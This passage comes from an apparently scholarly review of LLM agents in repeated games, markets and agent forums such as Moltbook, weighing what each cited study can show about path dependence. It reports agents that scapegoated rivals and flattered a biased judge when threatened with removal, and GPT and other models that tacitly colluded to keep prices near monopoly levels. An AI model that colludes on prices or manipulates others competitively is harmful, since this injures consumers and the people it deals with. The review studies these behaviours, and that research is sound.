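*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments with somewhat newer, though small, models. Most tournaments had 24 players, including hand-written strategies such as Grim Trigger. After each of five phases, strategies that had scored well gained copies and weak ones lost them. The prompt stated the fixed chance that a match would end after each round.

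The table shows the percentage of times a model cooperated immediately after it had cooperated and its rival had defected. The last column comes from a tournament among the three language models, a program that estimates its rival's strategy, and a random player.

| Model | Mixed field, 10% chance of ending | Mixed field, 25% chance | Random player re-added each phase, 10% chance | Three language models, 10% chance |
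|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.5 | 18.5 | 23.4 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.4 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 9.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not tested | not tested | not tested | 62.6 |

GPT-4o-mini forgave three times as often in the last tournament as in the first, although the payoffs and the chance of ending were the same. This may be because its rivals were different. A defection by Grim Trigger means that more will follow, whereas one by Claude 3 Haiku probably doesn't. The forgiveness rate only accounts for the previous round, but the models saw up to 20 earlier moves, so the rate reflects the rivals' records as well as the model's own readiness to forgive.

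If two copies of a model always followed the rates measured in the last tournament, they would return to mutual cooperation after a one-sided defection in an average of about 3 rounds for Claude 3 Haiku, 12 for GPT-4o-mini and 49 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Matches lasted nine or ten rounds on average and never more than 30, so two Claude agents would usually recover before the match ended, but two Gemini agents usually would not. This calculation assumes that each move depends only on the previous round, so the true times could be quite different.

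When each match had a 75 per cent chance of ending after every round, matches lasted about 1.3 rounds on average, and the opening move was often the only one. Gemini cooperated in only 2.2 per cent of rounds, and GPT-4o-mini in 95.7 per cent. By the third phase no copies of GPT-4o-mini were left, and Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so their results can't show whether chance in the early phases could have produced a different winner.

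The wording of the rules can also determine the opening moves. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) gave models two descriptions of a one-round game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 37.5 per cent of the time when the prompt gave the number of rounds as one, and 100 per cent when the prompt gave the chance of another round as zero. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost always defected under both descriptions.

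### After a win or a loss

Zheng and colleagues also studied wins and losses in rock-paper-scissors, using six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In 63 of 126 records of play between models, the next move depended significantly on whether the player had just won, lost or drawn. The same was true of 36 of 90 human players.

After a loss, GPT-4o and o1 switched more than 70 per cent of the time to the option that their last move would have beaten. For example, after losing with rock to paper, they would switch to scissors, which wins if the rival plays paper again.

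The researchers then tested the models against two programs. The first usually repeated a winning move, and the models finished 4.5 wins ahead of it on average over 50 rounds. The second usually switched after a win to the move it had just beaten, so after winning with paper it played rock. The models finished 6.4 wins behind this program, while people finished 6.4 ahead.

The models' habit could turn one loss into several. The second program made its usual switch after 80 per cent of its wins, so an agent that always switched from rock to scissors after such a loss would lose the next round 80 per cent of the time. Losing streaks would last five rounds on average and then end by themselves, so an early loss would have no lasting effect unless the resulting score had consequences, such as elimination.

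### Debates with elimination

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told four agents that they were in a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would be "removed from the platform." (This is a different team from the Ma and colleagues who tested debating judges.) The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, and each wrote a new proposal every round after reading the whole debate so far. In the control, the same models debated without this threat.

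A judge model scored the proposals for puffery (inflated claims about the agent's own work), incendiary tone, aggressiveness and sycophancy. Over-competition is the average of these four scores. A larger group of ten agents added six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Task | Ordinary debate, 4 agents | Threat, 4 agents | Threat and fair judge, 4 agents | Threat, 10 agents | Threat and fair judge, 10 agents |
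|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding obscure facts | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Research proposals | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

The threat had a much larger effect on the two open-ended tasks. For essays, aggressiveness rose from 0.14 to 1.17 and incendiary tone from 0.24 to 1.62. These averages cover whole debates, so they don't show whether the behaviour grew as the agents interacted. Like the competitive instructions in the stereotype tests, the prompt could have produced it from the first round.

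The best evidence of growth comes from a version in which the agents voted each round to remove whoever had made the worst proposal. Ma and colleagues scored the reasons agents gave for their votes, including scapegoating, or criticising an opponent to save oneself.

| Behaviour and task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressiveness, essays | 1.33 | 1.59 | 1.43 |
| Aggressiveness, research proposals | 1.44 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
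| Scapegoating, essays | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Scapegoating, research proposals | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Stated wish to win, essays | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Stated wish to win, research proposals | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.97 |

Scapegoating and the stated wish to win rose steeply, but aggressiveness rose only once, between the first two rounds. Aggressiveness was also high from the start, perhaps because agents had to name the worst proposal, and calling an opponent's ideas incomplete or inferior counted as aggressive under the scoring instructions.

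Even the rise in scapegoating could have happened without any agent changing. Claude Opus 4 usually left first and Grok 4 second, so the third-round scores come mainly from Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. If those two scapegoated more than the others from the beginning, the average would rise as the others left. The vote also changes as the group shrinks, because when only two agents remain, each can survive only by voting against the other. Following each model separately would test the first explanation, and running three rounds of votes without removing anyone would test both.

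Feedback also affected the agents' behaviour. The fair judge, which commented on each proposal's quality, reduced over-competition in every task. Its effect on the work was mixed. The factuality score for essays, which had fallen from 0.50 to 0.26 under the threat, recovered to 0.36, but accuracy in finding facts fell from 0.20 to 0.10. A biased judge that always praised one agent made agents more sycophantic, though less aggressive and incendiary. Peer judging lowered over-competition about as much as the fair judge did, to 0.70 for essays and 0.59 for research proposals.

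Over-competition was lower with ten agents than with four on all three tasks, but Ma and colleagues don't consider the difference significant. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of group size, because several of the added models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, were less competitive than the original four.

After the debates, each agent answered a questionnaire twice, once after being told it had won and once after being told it had lost, regardless of the actual result. Nothing else in the questionnaire changed. When asked why it had been too competitive, o3 blamed the rules 7 per cent of the time as a winner and 86 per cent as a loser. Claude Opus 4 showed the opposite pattern, blaming them 42 per cent of the time as a winner and 2 per cent as a loser. Being told of a win or a loss can therefore change how a model explains the same debate, but the agents played no further rounds,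 so the effect on later play is unknown.

### Cooperation across generations

In the donor game, an agent's early moves can affect how strangers treat it later. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play it as follows:

1. Each agent writes a strategy and receives 10 units of a resource.
2. In each of 12 rounds, the software pairs agents at random, with one as the donor and the other as the recipient. They swap roles in the next round, with new partners.
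3. The donor sees how the recipient has behaved in the past and decides how much to give. The recipient gets twice that amount.
4. After the last round, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents write their own strategies after reading the survivors', and a new game begins. This continues for ten generations.

The average holding grows from 10 units to about 394 by the end of a game if every donor gives half of what it has, and stays at 10 if nobody gives. A donor benefits from giving only if other agents later reward it, a mechanism called indirect reciprocity.

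A donor can reward generosity only if it knows how the recipient has behaved. In a standard model of reputation, donors that give only to agents with a good record can hold out against agents that never give if qb > c, where q is the chance of knowing a recipient's record, b is the benefit of a gift and c is its cost. Gifts double in value here, so b = 2c and the condition becomes q > ½. Agents that give to everyone can still undermine the system, because they do as well as the discriminating donors while everyone is generous, and if they become common, an agent that never gives can prosper.

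In Vallinder and Hughes's experiments, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended with much higher average scores than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which beat groups of GPT-4o agents. Claude agents developed increasingly elaborate ways of punishing agents that didn't give, including checks on how a recipient's earlier partners had treated others. GPT-4o agents became more distrustful from one generation to the next. When agents could spend their own resources to punish others, Claude groups scored higher still, but the other two models didn't benefit.

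Runs on the same model also ended differently, and Vallinder and Hughes suggest that the outcome depends on which strategies happen to appear in the first generation. This is plausible because the survivors' strategies go into the prompts of all the new agents. But chance events in later generations could also cause the variation. To test this, researchers could restart each of several saved first generations many times and check whether runs with the same start end more alike than runs with different starts.

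The differences between models may not result from selection either. New agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, so a model that tends to write generous strategies could drift towards generosity even if survival were random, as texts drifted in the telephone game. Selection by wealth alone would favour agents that give less, unless others punish them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule out such a drift, and includes a condition without selection in its experiment. The equivalent in the donor game would be to choose the six survivors at random.

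### Three causes of the same change

Suppose an agent starts politely, loses twice and then turns hostile. It may be responding sensibly to a rival that has exploited it. It may be copying hostile language from earlier in its prompt. Or other agents may have seen its record and begun to treat it badly, in which case its reputation is the cause. The transcript could look the same in all three cases, but the causes predict different results when an experimenter changes one thing:

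| Change | If the agent responds to the rival's record | If it copies the tone | If its reputation is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite earlier messages in neutral language but keep every move and score | Hostility continues | Hostility fades | Hostility continues |
| Replace the rival with a newcomer that knows nothing of the past, but leave the old messages in the prompt | Hostility stops | Hostility continues | Hostility stops |
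| Hide the agent's record from the other agents but not from the agent itself | Hostility continues | Hostility continues | Others treat it better, and hostility fades |

The first change separates copying from the other two causes, and the third separates reputation from a response to the rival.

Copied hostility can't explain why GPT-4 never cooperated again after its scripted rival defected, because the prompt contained only rules, moves and scores. The sentence about mistakes supports retaliation as the explanation, since it made the defection look less deliberate without changing the rival's moves. But GPT-4's own past defections were also in the prompt, and a model that tends to repeat itself would have kept defecting. To separate retaliation from repetition, an experimenter could change the record to show GPT-4 cooperating after the rival's defection, then see what it does next.

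The tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros rule out reputation as a cause, because each agent saw only its moves against its current rival. In the Hunger Game Debate, every agent read every earlier proposal, so a hostile third round could be a reply to an attack, an imitation of its tone or several agents turning against the same agent, and theDebate doesn't separate these three causes.

The donor game comes closest to isolating reputation. Vallinder and Hughes say they paired agents so that no two met twice, which would leave donors with no earlier dealings to repay. Taken literally, this is impossible, because each agent has only 11 possible partners for 12 rounds. If roles alternate strictly, each has only six, because agents who give in odd rounds can meet only those who give in even rounds. Swapping the histories attached to two recipients would test the effect of reputation more directly.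 If donors respond to reputation, the amount they give should depend on the history they see, whichever agent it is attached to.

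## Can early prices and sales fix the later course of a market?

Past rounds can affect later ones in more ways in a market than in a two-player game, because sales also bring a seller money, customers and reviews. In experiments, identical markets run by identical agents have ended with very different prices, and one restaurant has often taken nearly all the business from a rival. It is less clear whether the first few rounds decided these outcomes. In auctions where every round starts fresh, bidding errors were the same at the end as at the beginning.

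### How a lead can feed itself

Suppose two restaurants open on the same day with the same money, and 55 of the first 100 customers happen to choose restaurant A. A can use the extra revenue to hire a better chef or advertise more. A's customers also write more reviews, from which the owner can learn what to change and the next day's customers get more reasons to choose A. The reviews can help A even if the food at both restaurants stays the same.

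Whether the lead grows depends on how strongly customers respond to it. For example, suppose each day's odds of choosing A equal the previous day's odds raised to a power a. The table shows the expected percentage of customers who choose A.

| Day | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 59.9 |
| 3 | 51.3 | 55.0 | 69.1 |
| 4 | 50.6 | 55.0 | 83.3 |
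| 5 | 50.3 | 55.0 | 96.1 |

When a is 1, the expected lead neither grows nor shrinks, as in the Pólya urn. A small chance lead grows into a near-monopoly only in the last column. But A could also take nearly all the trade without any feedback if its food was better from the first day. A large market share is therefore weak evidence that an early lead reinforced itself.

### Two restaurants and 50 customers

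Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CompeteAI*, tested this kind of competition in a virtual town. Two GPT-4 agents each managed a restaurant, and GPT-4 agents also played 50 customers with different incomes, tastes and diets. Each day went as follows:

1. The managers read their accounts, their customers' comments, and their rival's menu, customer numbers and comments from the day before.
2. They could then change the menu, hire a different chef or advertise.
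3. The customers read both restaurants' scores, advertisements, menus and comments, and each had to eat at one of the two.
4. After the meal, some customers left comments for others to read.

Half of a dish's quality score depended on the chef's salary and half on the cost of the dish relative to its price. The rules therefore guaranteed that a richer restaurant could buy better food.

Each run lasted 15 days. Zhao and colleagues called a run winner-take-all if, after the first five days, one restaurant kept more than 80 per cent of the customers until the end. This happened in six of nine runs with individual customers. In six other runs, most customers belonged to groups, such as families, couples, friends or colleagues, and each group discussed where to eat and went with the majority. Only one of these six runs was winner-take-all.

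In the run that Zhao and colleagues describe in detail, most customers chose the first restaurant on day one, partly for its prices and varied menu. They gave it an average score of 7.2, while its rival got 6.0, and the higher score and better comments then attracted more customers. This is consistent with an early lead that reinforces itself. But the first restaurant also served better food on day one, so it might have won even if customers had never seen a score or a comment.

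Runs with the scores and comments hidden would distinguish between the two explanations. Hashemi and colleagues used this control in their song market. It would also help to know how often the leader on day 1 was the winner on day 15. Dish quality rose by similar amounts at the two restaurants (0.26 and 0.22 on average), but these averages don't separate winners from losers, so they can't show whether leaders used their revenue to pull ahead.

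Zhao and colleagues think groups prevented winner-take-all outcomes because they were more willing to try something new. Individual customers gave a restaurant's reputation as a reason nearly three times as often as groups did, and groups mentioned exploring new dishes about twice as often as individuals did. The explanation is plausible, but there were few runs. If grouping made no difference, a gap at least as large as six out of nine runs against one out of six would still arise about 12 per cent of the time.

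The definition of winner-take-all is also harder to meet when customers decide in groups. Putting 40 of the 50 customers into 15 groups leaves 25 separate decisions a day, so daily shares vary more by chance. Suppose each decision independently goes to the leading restaurant with probability 0.9. With 50 decisions a day, the leader stays above 80 per cent for ten days in a row in 78 per cent of runs. With 25 decisions of equal weight, it does so in 36 per cent. Real customers have fixed tastes and would vary less from day to day, but having fewer decisions could still explain some of the difference between runs with and without groups.

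### Two sellers and a shared price level

In a pricing market, a price level shared by all the sellers may persist. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents sold competing products for 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 past periods of both firms' prices and its own sales and profits, along with the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. The agents could not exchange messages and were not told how demand depended on price.

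Each unit cost 1 to supply. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its own price alone, was about 1.47. The monopoly price, which would maximise the two sellers' joint profit, was about 1.93.

Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with each of two prompts. Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the second mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Over the last 50 periods, prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. With the first, they were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the firms' profits came close to the maximum. When asked, agents with the first prompt also answered that lower prices sell more, so a lack of information doesn't explain the difference. Prices also rose above the competitive level with a much newer model,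 GPT-5.2.

This shows that a few words can have a lasting effect on prices, but it isn't path dependence. The words were in the prompt in every period, so they could affect the last price even if the first 299 periods had no influence on it.

Fish and colleagues fitted a regression to periods 101 to 300 that predicts an agent's price from both firms' prices in the previous period. If the rival had priced 10 cents lower, an agent with the first prompt priced about 1 cent lower. With the second prompt, the response was 0.2 cents and hard to distinguish from zero. Agents also stayed close to their own last price, especially with the first prompt.

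Fish and colleagues interpret this as a scheme of rewards and punishments that fade over several periods. These estimates imply that punishments fade quickly. If both agents followed the rule for the first prompt and one made a one-off price cut of 10 cents, the average of the two prices would be 5 cents lower at first, 1.7 cents lower after two periods and 0.3 cents lower after five.

An isolated price cut would therefore have no lasting effect through this channel. But the regression gives each firm in each run its own baseline, and the firm's price returns to that baseline. The regression doesn't explain why some markets have higher baselines than others, and early prices could be the reason.

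Another of their experiments came closer to testing this. They reset all 42 markets to points between periods 2 and 13 and replaced one agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price was 0.039 higher than in the original run, or about 5 per cent of the monopoly mark-up over cost. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered the next price by 0.038. (The researchers also erased the agent's insights each time, but that alone can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.)

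A plan from one period thus affects the price in the next, but Fish and colleagues compared only that one price. They could have tested whether a sentence in period 5 changes where a market ends up by running the altered markets to period 300.

### Identical markets that end apart

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) expanded the same market to four sellers and used newer models, each the cheapest from its provider. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, for 200 periods per run. The table shows the markets where all four sellers used the same model. It sorts the runs by their last 50 periods, first by profit and then by whether prices were far too high or below cost.

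| Model | Average price | Near-monopoly profit | In between | Near-competitive profit | Far above monopoly price | Below cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 17 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 2 |

Runs with the same model started with the same prompt and an empty history, so chance should account for their differences. The differences are clearest with DeepSeek, where half of the markets slid to between 1.21 and 1.43 through a series of one-cent price cuts and the other half settled between 1.6 and 2.2. But Lee collected the runs on two days and can't rule out that a provider changed its model in between. DeepSeek's average profits were higher on the second day, though that could be due to chance.

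Differences between runs also lasted. For each model, Lee ranked the 20 runs by profit in periods 51 to 100 and again in periods 151 to 200. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.98 for Claude, 0.96 for GPT, 0.81 for Gemini and 0.79 for DeepSeek. This is good evidence of lock-in, but it doesn't show that the opening moves caused it. Most of the markets that settled had done so by period 30, well before the first ranking. Rankings from periods 2 to 10 would be more informative about the effect of the opening moves.

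The GPT result is odd because none of those 20 markets settled on a price. Sellers kept moving their prices slightly towards one another's, yet the markets that were most profitable in the second quarter of a run were nearly always the most profitable at the end. Prices in a market can evidently keep changing without leaving the range they have drifted into.

Four of the Gemini markets became stuck at their opening price of 3.00, a clear case of lock-in. At that price, each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. Under the study's demand formula, a seller that cut its price by 10 cents would have earned about 40 per cent more, and all four sellers would have gained nearly as much by making the same cut together. The agents nonetheless described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

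The opening price alone can't explain why these four markets froze. Every Gemini agent in the study opened at 3.00, and the other 16 markets moved away from that price, so whatever separated the two groups happened after the opening move. Agents in the frozen markets must have tried other prices and come back, because virtually every Gemini agent changed its price at least once between periods 2 and 30.

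Sellers also became less responsive to price cuts over time. In periods 2 to 30, Gemini and Claude agents lowered their price about half the time after a rival newly undercut them, but later they did so only about one time in five. High prices therefore survived partly because agents responded less often to undercutting, whereas theories of collusion usually explain such prices by the threat of retaliation.

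Results from markets that mix models suggest that some sellers' high opening prices may influence where the other sellers' prices settle. Lee measures profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. Markets with four DeepSeek sellers averaged 0.24, while those with two DeepSeek and two Gemini sellers averaged 0.73. None of the differences for particular mixtures is statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The models also differ in many ways besides their opening prices, which Lee didn't vary separately.

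If Gemini did raise prices, it gained less from the higher prices than its rivals did. In the markets it shared with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and DeepSeek's lower price brought it more customers and profit. A high price level benefits every seller, especially those charging slightly less, whereas the early advantage in the restaurant town belonged to one seller.

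### Sharing out goods and choosing quantities

Firms that sell several goods can also avoid competition by dividing the goods between them. Lin and colleagues (2024; a different team from the one that tested clarifications) had two firms run by GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 choose how much of two goods to produce. As Lee summarises the result, each firm withdrew from the good that the other could make more cheaply, although they could not communicate. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports a replication in the same market with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

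This is evidence of collusion but not of path dependence, because an observer could have predicted from the firms' costs, before the first sale, which good each firm would end up with. If both firms had the same costs, either division of the goods would suit them equally well, and early sales could determine which one emerged. A researcher could also script the first few rounds so that each firm started with the good it makes less efficiently, then see whether they swapped.

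*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, by Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), gives a more direct hint that the first move matters. Agents running on Gemini Pro chose how much of a single good to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. The agents moved to the competitive outcome when prompted to consider only the current round. When prompted to maximise their total over many rounds, they changed their quantities very slowly, and their behaviour depended on their random first action. Yao and colleagues report this in two sentences without data, so the size of the effect is unknown.

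When firms adjust slowly, their first actions can look more important than they are. In one example with two firms, the competitive quantity is 5 each, and a firm's most profitable reply to a rival's quantity x is (15 − x)/2. If both firms start at 9 and always choose this reply, each produces 3, 6, 4.5 and 5.25 in the next four rounds, so the starting point soon stops mattering. If they instead move only 5 per cent of the way towards that reply in each round, 46 per cent of the initial gap from 5 remains after ten rounds, but only 2 per cent remains after 50. A ten-round experiment would therefore show a strong effect of the first action, even though this market can only settle at 5 each.

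A long horizon can also increase the number of possible outcomes. Each firm earns 25 per round at the competitive quantity and about 28 if both cut to 3.75. Firms that expect to meet again have reason to keep to any quantity in between, as long as each expects the other to do the same. In one run, both firms began at 5, one cut to 4 and then to 3.75, and the other had followed by the fifth round.

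That agreement also resumed after the rival broke it. Yao and colleagues scripted the rival to raise its output to 5.625 in the sixth round, and the agent retaliated by producing 5. When the rival then cut its output to 2.5, the agent immediately returned to 3.75. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection, so the effect of an early hostile move may differ between games and models.

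### Fifteen auctions without a trend

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) looked for changes in how GPT-4o bidders bid over 15 rounds of sealed-bid auctions. Before each new bid, the bidders read a record of their own past values, wins and profits and of everyone's earlier bids.

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so each bidder should bid less than the item is worth to it. With three bidders and values spread evenly upwards from zero, the theoretical bid is two thirds of the bidder's value. Shah and colleagues measured the average distance between actual and theoretical bids, divided by the average theoretical bid. This error barely changed, from 0.2523 in the first five rounds to 0.2524 in the last five.

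In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and bidders do best by bidding their true value. The error in this auction rose from 0.1282 to 0.1447, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The first-price result looks like a persistent bias. In separate one-round auctions, GPT-4o mostly bid too much. An error of about a quarter leaves plenty of room for improvement, but ten rounds of feedback neither corrected nor increased it.

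However, early rounds had little chance to affect later ones in this set-up. Shah and colleagues gave bidders new values in every round, reminded them of this in their prompts, and warned them not to assume that patterns would repeat. Winners also couldn't use their profits to gain an advantage in the next round. As in the urn, an unchanged average doesn't rule out path dependence. The researchers could check for it by comparing each group's later bids with its own early prices.

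### What makes history matter

The auctions and the restaurants differ most clearly in what a bidder or seller carries into the next round. A restaurant kept its money, chef and comments, which all affected its chances the next day, while a bidder kept only information, most of it irrelevant to the new values. Early events should matter more in a market where success changes a firm's resources or reputation than in one where it only adds to the record of past rounds.

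But the pricing agents also kept little besides information, and their markets still ended at very different prices. Their early prices could matter because the market could settle at many price levels. If all four sellers charge 1.80 and expect the others to stay there, none has an obvious reason to move, and the same is true at 2.00. The quantity game with one-round agents could settle at only one point, so its starting quantities had no lasting effect.

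A market's later course also depends on how long agents keep experimenting. In Lee's frozen Gemini markets, agents could have discovered higher profits at any time by cutting prices slightly, but they had stopped trying new prices. A single model that keeps experimenting can prevent this. Only 11 of 100 markets with GPT sellers settled on a price, compared with 102 of 120 without them. When GPT was paired with each of three other models, earlier and later profits were also less strongly correlated (0.54 to 0.71) than in markets where all sellers used that other model. These estimates are rough because each is based on 20 runs.

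None of the pricing experiments changed an early price and followed the market to its end. DeepSeek's markets would suit this test, since about half of them already end at each price level. A researcher could make all four sellers open at 1.40 in 20 runs and at 2.00 in another 20, then let them set their own prices for 200 periods. If the two sets of final prices were alike, the opening price would have no lasting effect, and something in the later periods would have to cause the split.

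## What has been observed outside controlled experiments?

Lee could run the same pricing market 20 times, but a public website where agents meet has only one history. Records from such a site cover far more agents than any laboratory study, and they can show that attention is concentrated on a few accounts or that agents become more repetitive. But they can't show what would have happened if a different post had come first. They also don't separate the agents' influence on one another from everything else that changed at the same time, including the models, the site's ranking rules and the owners' instructions.

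### Moltbook and its owners

Most of the evidence comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents post in topic-based communities, comment and vote. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 agents up to 6 October. The number of weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 soon after launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that. Because of spam, fewer than 1 per cent of posts held about half of the comments, and the researchers excluded those posts.

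According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write the files that set their agents' beliefs, topics and posting rules. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. An owner who gives many agents similar instructions will get similar posts, even if the agents never read each other's.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate agents that acted on their own from those that people prompted. The software wakes each agent at set intervals, usually of four hours or more, so an agent that nobody prompts should post fairly regularly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap, and classed agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts in two weeks, 15.3 per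 cent were classed as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced.

The first share is probably too low. Each time an agent wakes, it decides whether to post, and if it posts with probability p, its ratio is √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the times it wakes, without any prompting, has a ratio of 0.71, which is too high to count as autonomous. The site also shut down for 44 hours during those two weeks. If the calculation includes that gap, an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours has a ratio just over 1 and counts as human-influenced.

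The shutdown also provided a check on the method, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Timing therefore seems to partly reflect owners' involvement, although the overall figure of 36.9 per cent doesn't match the 54.8 per cent reported elsewhere in the paper.

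Li also traced six themes that drew wide attention, including a religion based on crustaceans, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent. This is weak evidence that people invented them, because only 15.3 per cent of the classified agents were autonomous. If themes started at random among the classified agents, there would be about a 37 per cent chance that none of the six came from an autonomous one. The evidence of manipulation is stronger for comments, since four accounts wrote 32 per cent of them.

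### Votes and early arrival

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,040 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days. The Gini coefficient across accounts was 0.601 for posts but 0.992 for upvotes, and 1 per cent of accounts received 97 per cent of the upvotes. One post had 886,840 upvotes, although only 15,083 accounts in the data had posted or commented. Other accounts could vote without posting or commenting, but bulk-registered accounts are a plausible source of so many upvotes.

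The degree of inequality depends on the sample and on what researchers count. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*, a 2026 analysis of 28,683 posts, reports a Gini coefficient of 0.68 for upvotes per post but 0.91 for comments. The paper suggests that Moltbook's "hot page" may have concentrated attention by showing agents posts that were already popular. This feedback loop could occur even if agents ignored vote counts and read whatever appeared first.

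Default settings can also concentrate posts in one community without an early lead. Every new agent automatically joins a community called "general", which received 63 per cent of all posts over 60 days, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026).

Price and colleagues sorted accounts by the date of their first post. Accounts in the earliest quarter averaged 1,692 upvotes, and those in the next three averaged 33, 16 and 1.9. The medians for the earliest and latest quarters were 21 and 1, so a few famous accounts don't explain the whole difference. However, early accounts had more time to collect votes, and may also have had more skilled owners, promotion from the site or less competition. The average time between an account's first and last action was 85 hours in the earliest quarter and 0.7 hours in the latest.

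A fairer comparison would count only the votes that each account's first post received in its first 24 hours. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that most posts went quiet within a few hours, so this window would capture most of the attention a typical post gets.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, measured influence from each day's comments, giving more weight to comments from influential agents. The top agents' share of influence fell sharply after the first few days, and different agents held the top positions on different days. This is compatible with the large early lead in total votes, because an account that wins a million votes in its first week and none afterwards can stay at the top of an all-time ranking. Lock-in would require the account's early success to keep attracting new attention.

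At launch, the number of comments per post followed a power law, as simple models of cumulative advantage predict. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that the lognormal, another heavy-tailed distribution, fitted better over eight months. Either shape could also arise without feedback if posts differed enough in their appeal, so the shape alone can't show whether feedback produced it.

### Did agents become more alike?

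Li, Li and Zhou found little sign that agents influenced one another's writing. They converted posts into numerical vectors that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. The average vector soon changed little from day to day, but the vectors of individual posts stayed far apart. They also compared the first and second halves of each agent's posts and found that agents were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it.

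Two further tests looked for direct influence:

- **Votes.** They took ten consecutive posts by an agent and identified the best- and worst-scoring 30 per cent. The agent's next ten posts were no more likely to move towards the successful ones than if the scores had been shuffled at random.
- **Comments.** They compared an agent's 20 posts before and after it commented on another agent's post. Its writing moved no closer to that post than to a random post from the same day.

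The second test could miss a modest influence. Agents may comment on a post because it matches a subject they happen to be writing about, and they would tend to drift away from that subject afterwards. Influence from the post could offset the drift and leave an average change of zero. The random posts don't control for this, because the agents didn't choose them. Similarity of meaning is also a poor measure of opinion, since posts for and against the same proposal can have similar vectors.

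*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached a nearly opposite conclusion from a month of activity by 148,000 agents. It reports that agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms. The two studies conflict on rewards, but their findings on convergence could both be true. An agent might copy a community's format when it posts there and write as before elsewhere, which would produce local norms without changing its average output much.

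In a longer record, agents' output narrowed, mostly towards subjects they had already written about themselves. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, analysed 13.5 million posts and comments up to mid-June, focusing on 30,076 agents that posted regularly. They measured how varied each agent's output was within a week, and how much it differed from the most similar posts and comments by other agents. On their scale, the distance between identical texts is 0, and the distance between two unrelated Reddit posts is about 0.89.

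| Measure | Moltbook average | Reddit average | Weekly change within the same agents | Difference per week of age among agents in the same calendar week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of own output | 0.49 | 0.79 | −0.013 | −0.010 |
| Distance from closest output by others | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.0024 | −0.0016 |

In agents' first four weeks (fourth column), variety fell by nearly 3 per cent of its average level each week, while distance from other agents fell by less than 1 per cent. When changes that affected the whole site at once are removed (last column), the decline in distance is no longer clearly different from zero. Among 2,612 agents observed for at least four weeks, 65 per cent became less varied, but only 45 per cent moved closer to others. Neither measure fell among Reddit users.

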